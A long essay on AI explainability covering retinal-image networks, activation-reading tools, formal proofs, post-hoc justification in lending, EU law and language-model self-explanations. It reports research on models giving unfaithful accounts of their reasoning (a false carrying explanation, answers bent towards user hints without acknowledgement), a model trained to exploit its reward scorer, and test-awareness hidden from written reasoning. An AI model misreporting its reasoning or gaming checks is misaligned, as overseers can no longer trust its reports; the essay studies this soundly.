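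Neural networks can tell from a photograph of the retina whether the patient is male or female. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, clinicians who wrote no code trained a network on 84,743 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health database. The network had an AUC of 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On 252 photographs from an eye hospital, it was right 78.6 per cent of the time. Clinicians knew of no distinct difference between male and female retinas. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites experimental evidence that ophthalmologists do no better than chance at telling them apart.

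The practical value is small, since a doctor can ask the patient. The case is still useful because the right answer is known for every photograph and doctors start with no skill at the task, so any improvement would be easy to measure.

Finding out what the networks use is harder. The network from the first study was right for 85.4 per cent of healthy eyes in the hospital's photographs, but only for 69.4 per cent of eyes with disease at the fovea. This suggests that the fovea matters, though diseased eyes may also differ in other ways. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes another team's network for which the optic disc was important. Even if both findings are right, a doctor who knows to look at the fovea still doesn't know what a man's fovea looks like. A heat map over the photograph would also show her only where to look.

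Researchers have made more progress by measuring features that already had names. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work on young adults that combined measurements of colour, the optic disc and the blood vessels. Women's retinas were greener and bluer in the photographs, their optic discs were more oval, and one of the main arteries ran closer to the fovea. Together, the measurements predicted sex with an AUC of 0.779, while networks in other studies have reached 0.93 and 0.97. The gap could mean that the networks also use signs nobody has described, though the comparison is rough because the groups of patients differ.

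A teacher can point to an oval disc, and students can try to judge new photographs without a computer. If they do better than chance, they have learned something true about eyes. But their success wouldn't show that the network uses the disc's shape, because researchers found that sign by measuring eyes, not by examining the network. The network's success shows that there is something to find in the photographs, and researchers can look for it without knowing how the network works. To show that the network uses the disc's shape, they would have to alter the shape in photographs and check whether the network's answers changed.

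### Translating activations into text

Language models seem to offer a shortcut because they can write. A language model computes thousands of activations at each token of a text, and several recent tools try to turn these activations into sentences people can read.

An activation oracle is a language model that takes as input another model's activations and a question in ordinary English. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained such models partly on questions with known answers and partly on guessing the surrounding text from the activations, which needs no human labels. The aim was for them to answer questions unlike those in their training, including ones about information that is in the activations but not in the text.

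An oracle can sometimes guess a plausible answer from the question alone. If a researcher asks whether a model has taken the user for a Russian, for example, the oracle can reply without using the activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10 per cent in either direction. When they asked one about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, it confidently made up a story about memorable brand names. They attribute this partly to their simple training recipe. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also criticises the standard training data, and proposes using better conversations and activations from several layers and tokens at once.

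A natural language autoencoder works without questions. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation vector h into a passage of text z, and the second tries to rebuild h from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for making the error

$$\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2$$

small, where ĥ(z) is the rebuilt vector. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains the reason for the second model. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check the text directly, but anyone can compare the rebuilt activation with the original.

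The first model writes nonsense without preparation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began by training both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. After this stage, the rebuilt vectors accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the originals. Further training raised this to between 60 and 80 per cent.

### Checking the translation

A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the text is true. The two models could in principle develop a private code, in which odd word choices carry information that no human reader would notice. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the texts.

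The texts still contain many false statements. Given an activation from a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. As is usual, it got the theme right but the detail wrong. Statements that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. But the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstructions kept improving, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show that any given sentence is correct. Deleting a true statement harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too unreliable to tell which individual statements were true.

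These checks work because anybody can read the original passage. They don't cover statements about what the model was planning or assuming, which people want most. The best evidence for those statements comes from intervening on the model or finding confirmation elsewhere.

In one intervention, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet that began with someone grabbing a carrot. The model normally ended it with "rabbit", and the translation of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited that translation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese", and the related rhymes to match. They rebuilt activations from the original and edited translations, then pushed the model's activations in the direction of the difference. The model switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The word "rabbit" in the translation was therefore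 connected to something that influenced the rhyme, even though much of the surrounding text was invented.

In one case, evidence from outside the autoencoder confirmed what researchers had learned with it. An early version of the same model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's texts referred to Russian well before anything in the message gave a plausible reason to. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples.

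Sometimes there is no such record. Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude represented a situation as a test when its written reasoning didn't mention one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied the circumstances and checked whether the autoencoder's texts changed as expected. References to testing were more common in evaluations than in ordinary use, increased when the researchers pushed the activations towards a "this is a test" direction, and tended to decrease when they made the prompts more realistic. On 7 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of the transcripts produced such references even though the model hadn't written that it was being tested. This is decent evidence that the texts reflect something real, but not that they measure it reliably. On one evaluation, they missed cases in which the model had openly written that it was being tested.

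The autoencoder also helped in a trial that resembles a real investigation. AI agents had to find out why a model behaved oddly. Its developers had deliberately trained it to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its responses. Agents that could use an autoencoder found this root cause more often, even without access to the training data, but they did not find significantly more of the odd behaviours themselves. The result also depended on the layer, since the output of an autoencoder for a later layer never explicitly mentioned the scoring system's flaws.

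The autoencoder can invent things because it is a full language model and can readily guess what usually goes with a theme. Simpler tools have less room for this. The Jacobian lens reads out concepts using one fixed linear calculation per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, refined it with a version that discards noisy data. The lens produces words rather than sentences, so it also provides less information than the autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the autoencoder's texts to form hypotheses and other methods to test them.

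Tools that read activations matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. In the December 2026 priorities update from Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. The team worries that people who can read only what a model writes will miss more of its faults, so it considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. The team also needs interpretability to investigate misbehaviour after the fact, because these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

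Nearly all of this concerns knowledge about the model rather than what the model has learned about the world. An engineer who finds out that Claude treated a user as Russian can repair the training data, but she hasn't learned any Russian. The translations are worth having even if nobody uses them to learn about the world. Still, a tool that described what a medical model had detected in a retina would need two separate checks, one to confirm that the model detected it and one to confirm that it holds in patients.

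### Proofs that a computer has checked

In mathematics, a separate program called a proof checker can remove the doubt about whether a model's output is correct. AI systems now write proofs in a formal language, and the checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier results. If the checker accepts the proof, the theorem is true, even if the model used shortcuts or approximations to find the proof.

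A mathematician who trusts the checker gains real knowledge, since she can now use the theorem in her own work, but she may still not know why it is true. A formal proof can break an argument into thousands of small steps, and she could verify each one without seeing the idea that connects them. She would then struggle to adapt the method to a related problem, or to say which of the theorem's assumptions she could drop. Similarly, a student who read MYCIN's rule about steroids had an accurate statement but no idea of the reason behind it.

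Mathematicians disagree about how much this should worry them. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports the views of two winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Akshay Venkatesh fears that AI could deprive mathematicians of their direct experience of understanding. Terence Tao is excited by the opportunities and expects mathematics to soon "look and feel altogether different".

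The comparison with MYCIN gives some reason for optimism, because a formal proof contains everything its conclusion needs, whereas MYCIN's rules left out the medical reasons behind them. Mathematicians can shorten the proof, look for the key step and try it elsewhere. Whether they will bother once the theorem is settled depends on how they choose to spend their time.

A proof also doesn't need to record how its author found it. The AI system may have tried many dead ends or started from a lucky guess, but the theorem is still true. Where an explanation came from does matter to the refused loan applicant, because no checker can confirm that the bank's reasons were good enough to refuse her.

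## Explanation as justification

A bank can have a good reason to refuse a loan but refuse it for a different one. If it gives the applicant only the good reason, it has justified the refusal without explaining how it came about. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) takes this distinction from *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (Biran and Cotton, 2017), where a justification explains why a decision is good but does not necessarily aim to explain how it was made. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) describes justifications slightly differently, as reasons that aim to make a decision acceptable. A persuasive letter that makes a bad decision acceptable to its recipient succeeds as a justification on this second definition but fails on the first.

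### A good reason that was not the cause

Philosophers of action draw a similar distinction between motivating reasons, which move a person to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of an act whether or not they move anybody. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the example of John, who fears that he has caught a blood-borne disease. He gives blood because he knows that the transfusion service will test it, and because this is less trouble than seeing his doctor. This motivating reason explains what he did. But he could have had the same test at his doctor's without putting other patients at risk, so the normative reasons favoured going there.

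Software has no motives, so the closest thing to a motivating reason in the bank's model is whatever actually produced its output. The idea of a normative reason applies unchanged, because normative reasons concern the decision itself.

Suppose a second applicant asks for a loan whose repayments would take 60 per cent of his monthly income. A careful lender would turn him down because he would probably fall behind. The bank's model also turns him down, but it does not use the size of the repayments. It subtracts 15 points for his postcode, which leaves him with a score of 42 per cent. If he lived across the river, he would have scored 57 per cent, above the cut-off of 50, and would have got a loan he could not afford.

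Suppose a bank's model refuses a man a loan, and the bank writes to him that the repayments would have taken too much of his income. This is true, it is a good reason to refuse him, and he finds it convincing. But it leads him to believe that the model has learned a sensible rule about repayments, which it has not. The model will refuse him again if he asks for half as much, and it may refuse his neighbour a small loan that she could easily repay.

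### The argument from acceptance

One argument against post-hoc explanations is that they are all somewhat like the bank's letter, because they are produced separately from the decision. Developers and lenders keep the kinds of explanation their audience accepts and drop the kinds it finds odd. What an audience accepts depends on what it already believes about good decisions, and the model may have worked quite differently. The fact that people accept an explanation is therefore no evidence that it shows how the model works.

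Lipton cautions against embracing post-hoc explanations, especially those "optimized to placate subjective demands", because developers might, intentionally or not, produce explanations that are plausible but misleading. He notes that people do this too, for example in hiring and university admissions, where talk of leadership or originality can hide discrimination.

Each step of the argument needs checking, starting with the claim that explanation and decision are separate. Designers of expert systems once separated them on purpose. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, thought that printed records of a program's steps, like MYCIN's, suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than its users. They argued that a good explanation must often reorganise the program's reasoning substantially and add other knowledge of the subject, so they treated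 explanation as a complex problem in its own right.

Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, calls the steps a program followed the line of reasoning. The line of explanation is the account a separate process builds afterwards by looking for plausible connections between parts of that reasoning. If the program's method was too complicated for a user, this process could substitute one the user would understand. Wick expected the separation to be useful beyond communication. A program might find exceptions to the rules it had learned by trying to justify them, just as people often notice something they had missed when they explain a problem to a colleague. Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, applied this reconstructive approach to manufacturing.

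A user who saw only the line of explanation could not tell where it departed from the line of reasoning. But an explanation produced separately from the decision can still be true, just as an investigator who had no part in a crash can find its cause. Wick and Thompson's explanations also depended partly on what the program had done, and LIME and SHAP get their numbers by running the model. Nearly every post-hoc method separates the explanation from the decision, but this alone doesn't show that the explanation is a mere justification.

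### How people explain their own choices

Wick defended reconstruction by pointing out that human experts do it too. They remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill in the rest from other knowledge, such as what they have read in textbooks. He thought this freedom might be one reason human explanations are so good. Psychologists have also found problems with how people reconstruct their reasoning.

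In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When they gave reasons for their choice, nobody mentioned the pair's position, and virtually all of them denied that it could have affected them.

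In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they used a conjuring trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People missed most of the swaps and explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. Some cited details that only that face had, such as earrings. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

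These people were sincere, and their reasons would have satisfied most listeners. The experiments show that people can give acceptable reasons when they have no access to the cause of their choice, or when they never made the choice they are explaining. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary life, where few decisions involve identical stockings or sleight of hand. They also have little bearing on feature attributions, since a program calculates SHAP values by a fixed procedure that doesn't involve finding a plausible reason. The comparison fits best where a person or a language model composes an explanation in words.

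### When acceptance is evidence

The claim that explainers select for acceptance also fits some explanations better than others. A second model that learns to imitate human explanations is rewarded for sounding like them, and a bank's letter-writers can learn which letters bring fewer complaints. Some researchers have openly aimed for justification. *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (2017) starts from the problem that a prediction is of limited use to people who can't justify trusting it. Miller notes that an explainer may want to create trust while the listener wants to understand. He writes that a less likely explanation may be better for creating trust if it is more convincing.

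People choose whether to use SHAP, how to set it up and which of its numbers to put in the letter to an applicant. Some of these choices can favor explanations that please the applicant, even though nobody tunes the SHAP formula itself for that purpose.

Whether selection of this kind favours the true cause depends on what the audience can check. Suppose applicants accept 90 per cent of both faithful and unfaithful explanations. Their acceptance then provides no information about which kind they received. Now suppose engineers who can run the model accept 90 per cent of faithful explanations but only 30 per cent of unfaithful ones. Their acceptance triples the odds that an explanation is faithful. In general, acceptance is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that the audience would have rejected an unfaithful explanation.

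The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one stated, but it does apply to the people who most need explanations. The second applicant has only his own file and the bank's letter, so he would accept the letter just as readily if it were false.

### Explainers who have something to lose

Defenders of LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals can reply that the bank's letter is the wrong comparison. A program computes these explanations from the model, and anyone with access to the model can test them. If the letter had contained a counterfactual about a smaller loan, running the model once would have shown that the counterfactual was wrong.

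*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck et al., 2022) argues that this doesn't protect the applicant. It distinguishes cooperative contexts, where everyone wants the most useful explanation, from adversarial ones, where the person explaining and the person receiving the explanation have opposed interests. Engineers debugging a model are in a cooperative context, and doctors using a diagnostic system are too, to a degree. A refused applicant who suspects discrimination is in an adversarial one. The bank knows she might use its explanation against it, so it has no incentive to give her real insight into its model.

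This matters more because a complicated model has no single mathematically correct way to divide responsibility for an output among the inputs. Someone has to choose a method, its settings and, for some methods, a reference dataset, which is the group of people the method compares the applicant with.

A simple example shows how much the reference dataset can matter. Suppose a model computes a score by adding one point for each £1,000 of income and subtracting 10 for each late payment. For such a model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average in the reference dataset. The first applicant earns £30,000 and has two late payments.

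| Reference dataset | Average income | Average late payments | SHAP value of income | SHAP value of late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | £45,000 | 0.6 | −15 | −14 |
| People in her occupation | £32,000 | 0.1 | −2 | −19 |

Both rows are correct. If the bank would rather not discuss how its model treats people in badly paid jobs, it can compare her with others in the same job, and the explanation will then attribute almost nothing to her income. Bordt and colleagues show the same effect in a small artificial example, where changing the reference dataset moved nearly all the attribution from one feature to the other.

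Counterfactuals leave just as much choice. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a standard German credit dataset with 20 features, and a bank could send any one of them.

The choice of model also affects which explanations are available, even when the models are about equally accurate. For a typical person in the German data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one kind of model also worked for another. On breast cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed only one measurement, while a random forest (which combines many decision trees) with similarly low error had none. An outsider would find it very hard to argue that the bank should have chosen the other model.

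All of this can happen without tampering. Other researchers have shown that people who want to deceive can make a model's explanations look harmless.

Bordt and colleagues also answer the point about checking. An outside examiner has to be able to run the model to check whether the explanations match it. Then she can test directly whether the model treats similar men and women differently, and she no longer needs the explanations. Even full access to the code and training data would not let her say which of several reasonable explanations was right.

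Bordt and colleagues go too far in calling the explanations useless at that point. An examiner can't try every input, and heat maps have led researchers to a copyright tag that nobody had thought to test for. Bordt and colleagues accept that the examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, but they care that she designs and runs the tests herself, and this seems right. The researchers found the copyright tag because they were using heat maps to look for the model's faults.

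Their claim that a complicated model has no "true internal reason" for a decision also needs qualifying. There may be no unique answer to how many points income contributed, but there is a definite answer to whether the model would have approved the second applicant at another address. A letter that cites repayments is wrong whichever explanation method is used, because the model did not use them. The bank can choose among many true statements, and the one it chooses may not suit the applicant's purposes.

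Repeated dealings can give the bank a reason to be truthful, because people come to trust an expert whose explanations keep turning out well, and an expert who is trusted can expect to be consulted again. Bordt and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for a single exchange. Most applicants get only one letter, so the bank has little of this incentive with them.

### Is justification the better aim?

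Babic and colleagues agree that the post-hoc methods LIME and SHAP rationalise decisions. But they think the mistake was to promise motivating reasons in the first place, because people are owed a justification. They propose that a reliable and justifiable model deserves trust even if nobody can explain it.

Part of their case is that people already trust things they don't understand. Doctors have recommended paracetamol for pain for decades, although researchers still don't fully know how it works. Trust in a drug rests on clinical trials and on the institutions that approve it.

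The main comparison is with judges. When an American appeal court reviews a trial judge's decision, it asks whether the reasons in her written opinion are sound and whether she made errors of law. It doesn't try to find out what really moved her, which even she may not know. The appeal judge may privately suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, is too friendly to the police, but what counts is the quality of her stated reasons.

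Babic and colleagues imagine a patient called Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. Tom wants to know whether the ranking is fair, and he couldn't learn that from a list of feature weights. Fairness here depends on how badly each patient needs a kidney, how likely each transplant is to succeed, and whether anything that should never count, such as race, has affected the order. They think people have to work this out by moral reasoning, and they are sceptical of leaving it to a program, because facts about what most people prefer don't settle what is right.

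Requiring justifications could do some good even though they can be false. A decision-maker who has to state a reason gives others something to challenge. Writing it down may also make the decision-maker stop and think, and a refused patient may feel that the hospital has treated him with respect. Babic and colleagues also admit that justifications might work as an "opiate for the masses" that placates people and suppresses criticism, which they consider a bad reason for having them.

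Others also doubt that a model's decisions should have to be explained. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* argues that a demand for explicable AI assumes we already have a list of acceptable considerations for the decision, and that such a list would rule out using machine learning at all. Babic and colleagues reply that a law school might agree to consider only university grades and an admissions test and still need a model to find the best way to combine them. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, compares explanations of AI with the everyday practice of explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires. These everyday explanations don't describe what happened in anybody's brain, but he thinks they can still justify what a person did.

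Justification is clearly worth having, because a faithful explanation of a racist decision doesn't make it any less racist. But several examples in *Justifiability and AI* suggest that causes matter more than its argument allows. The paper concedes in a footnote that an appeal judge would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe. The bribe would be relevant because it caused the ruling, even if the written opinion was good.

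In another example, a fully transparent and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating organs lowers a patient's chances if he drives a red sports car. Babic and colleagues use it to show, correctly, that understanding a system doesn't always increase trust in it. But people can discover the rule about cars only because the algorithm is transparent. If the hospital had merely given good reasons for each patient's place in the queue, nobody would have found out.

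Their flu example has the same difficulty. A hospital decides to treat the sickest patients first and finds that it has refused Black patients four times as often as white patients. The hospital's reason may still be a good one if the white patients really were sicker, but it may not be if the model was worse at recognising illness in Black patients. Finding out requires comparing the model's ratings with how ill the patients were. Nobody has to look inside the model to do this, but the question is still about what produced the refusals, and moral reasoning alone can't answer it.

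A reviewer who judged only the second applicant's case would accept his letter, since a bank should refuse loans that people can't repay, but she would reject it if she looked at the bank's decisions together and saw that affordable loans were going to only one side of the river. Babic and colleagues want reviewers to look at both the pattern of outcomes and the process behind it. Justifying a decision properly therefore takes a good deal of evidence about the model's behaviour, which a well-written reason for one refusal doesn't provide.

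### What European law requires

Lawyers have argued for years about whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The words "an explanation of the decision" appear only in the preamble, which has less legal force. Bordt and colleagues report broad agreement among scholars that the GDPR requires automated decisions to be justifiable, but Tajouri and colleagues find no explicit requirement of justification in its text. They also note that the EU's 2024 AI Act requires explanations without defining the word.

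The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled part of the question. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. When she asked how the agency had assessed her, it gave her a score and told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, this information was apparently contrary to the facts. It showed her to have very good credit, while the assessment that led to the refusal had found her unable to pay 10 euros a month.

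The agency refused to disclose more, saying its method was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled against it in 2019, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling held that the agency had already done enough. The customer sued again, and a court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. The expert also included the scores the agency had calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

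The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their personal data, in a concise and easily understood form. It must also explain the difference between the good score it sent the customer and the bad one it used.

The words "actually applied" mean that the company must give the causes of its decision. By this standard the second applicant's letter is inadequate, however good its reason, because repayments played no part in the model's decision. The purpose of giving the causes, according to the judgment, is to enable the person to state her point of view and contest the decision. The judgment doesn't require the company to show that its reasons were good, but she can argue that they were bad only if she knows which reasons it used.

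The court held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step counts as an explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. Yet the expert had wanted the formula and the other people's scores so that the customer could check what the agency told her. The qualities that make an explanation easy to follow may be quite different from those that make it possible to verify. The court left some room for verification by others. A company that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must show them to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austria may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

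*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, points out that the court doesn't decide the dispute itself, so the Austrian court had to apply the ruling. The right also applies only to fully automated decisions, which Tajouri and colleagues consider relatively rare in practice.

### Grounds for a challenge

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it again raises the problem of choosing which change to report. A high enough income would have made up for the second applicant's postcode, so the bank could leave out the postcode and truthfully tell him that a higher income would have changed the result.

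Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, ask what a person needs to challenge a decision. They separate this from recourse, which is finding out how to get a better decision next time. For recourse, a counterfactual has to involve something the person can change, such as income. For a challenge, it often has to involve something that should not have counted, such as race, which people usually can't change. A single counterfactual will therefore rarely serve both purposes. Following earlier writers, they call it "explanation hacking" when a decision-maker picks the counterfactuals that suit its own interests.

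A programmer might try to solve this by always reporting the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Huang and Grote object that there is no neutral way to measure which change is smallest. In their example, a job applicant called Kenji would have got the job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he had been white. Even if the year of experience counts as the smaller change, he should be able to use the counterfactual about race to demand a review.

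Checking each forbidden feature separately is also not enough. A model might reject a non-white woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. With n features that each have two possible values, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of changes to check, which is 3 for two features and 31 for five.

Other grounds for a challenge depend on knowledge that the counterfactual doesn't supply. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that he would have been rated low-risk if he were not a vegan. The link between veganism and fatigue makes sense for most people, because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. He has a good argument that the model is wrong about him, if he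 knows enough about iron and his illness to make it.

Counterfactuals are also a poor way to find clerical errors. If a bank has recorded the wrong debts for a mortgage applicant, the counterfactual she receives may concern something other than her debts. The bank could more simply show her the file and ask whether it is correct.

Huang and Grote propose letting people query the model themselves a limited number of times, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the subject and the model. The bank would then no longer choose the counterfactual. The proposal would cost money, and the bank would have to limit queries because enough answers could reveal private data or allow someone to copy the model. Huang and Grote call it a pragmatic response and accept that cost or privacy may sometimes count against it.

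Even a few queries to the model could help the second applicant. He could first resubmit his application, asking for half the loan. The model would refuse it with exactly the same score, which would be good evidence that the bank's letter had not given the cause of his refusal.

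## When a language model explains itself

A bank could have a language model read an application, decide on it and write the letter to the applicant. If the model refused her, the reasons in the letter would come from the same system that made the decision, and she could write back with questions. A self-explanation requires no access to the model's internals, unlike the tools that translate activations into text. It also reads like a person's account of a decision. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that explanations in ordinary language often give a strong impression of transparency, whether or not they are faithful.

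### Before and after the answer

A model can give its answer and then write a rationale, or it can first write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then answer. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought, though users may see only the final answer.

A rationale written after an answer can't have caused that answer. While writing the rationale, the model can draw on activations from its earlier calculation, so the rationale may contain some information about that calculation. But models learn to explain mostly from explanations that people have written, and a rationale can closely resemble those without accurately describing what the model did.

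A language model reads its chain of thought before answering, so the written reasoning can affect the answer, but the model might instead reach the answer through calculations it never wrote down. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. The answers depended on the written reasoning much more for some tasks than for others.

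A chain of thought can determine a model's answer and still leave out what mattered most. Suppose an applicant's postcode makes a model more pessimistic about his income. The model writes that his income looks unstable, and because of that sentence it refuses the loan. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. The reasoning in this example has causal faithfulness because the answer depends on it, but it lacks explanatory faithfulness because it doesn't disclose the postcode.

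Asking a model to explain its decision can also change that decision, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out. For example, the model may reject an applicant it would otherwise have approved.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case simple enough for researchers to compare a model's explanation with its calculation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. They then traced which features (internal patterns that respond to particular concepts) contributed to the answer.

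Two paths ran in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other dealt only with the last digit, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. This feature favoured answers ending in 5. Together the paths favoured 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This is the method children learn at school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do the sums "in its head" without that guidance.

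The reply seems to be false as a report of what the model did. Anthropic admits that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, so the researchers could have missed some carrying. But they did confirm that the last-digit feature affects what the model writes, and they did so with a citation, where a reader of the reply about carrying would not expect the model to use part of its addition method. The same feature is active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995, the year the model writes. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the year changed to 1998.

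The reply justifies the answer very well, because anyone can check its steps and they prove that the answer is 95 however the model found it. That is enough for a user who only wants the right sum, but the reply might mislead an engineer who wants to know where the model will go wrong. A person who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, which is ten too low, but a model that combines a poor estimate with the right last digit could presumably also be ten too high.

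Herrewijnen and colleagues want people to treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as faithful accounts of the model's reasoning. A doctor could check each point in a model's case for a diagnosis against the patient. They also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", which seems to conflict with this. I think the two claims can be reconciled by considering how the reader will use the explanation. The doctor acts on evidence about her patient, which she can check herself. A loan applicant who asks for a smaller loan because the letter gave the repayments as the reason for refusal is relying on the letter being right about the model.

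A model's written reasoning can misdescribe its computation even when it comes before the answer. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its chain of thought matched the features that were active, including one for the square root of 64. The researchers also asked it to work out the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do directly, and multiply it by 5, and they told it that a person had got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, apparently because 0.8 times 5 is 4. The cosine is about 0.76 in radians, so this explanation doesn't justify the answer either. When the researchers suggested a different answer, Claude's reasoning ended at that one.

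### Hints that go unmentioned

Tracing a calculation takes hours of work even for short prompts. In a quicker test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that favours one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

Young traces this design to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added cues such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers or an opinion attributed to an authority. The cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them. Chen and colleagues (2025) then tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

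Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, excluding one kind of hint that only reordered the options. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning in each case had depended on the hint. In a second method, any telltale phrase was enough, such as a mention of what the professor believed, and a panel of three language models judged the remaining cases.

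| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
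| All hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor hint is second from bottom in one column and top in the other. A model that mentions the professor's opinion but then argues for the answer on other grounds can count as faithful by one method and not by the other. Any figure for how often models admit to using hints therefore depends heavily on what counts as an admission.

Scores also varied widely between models, from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly double its earlier result. To explain the increase, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit and his grading more lenient, and that the model itself may have changed.

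These results concern the chain of thought. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5 per cent of the chains mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent for the chains and zero for the answers. Young takes this to mean that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. That may be too strong, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Whatever the reason for the omission, an applicant who sees only the letter won't learn what influenced the decision.

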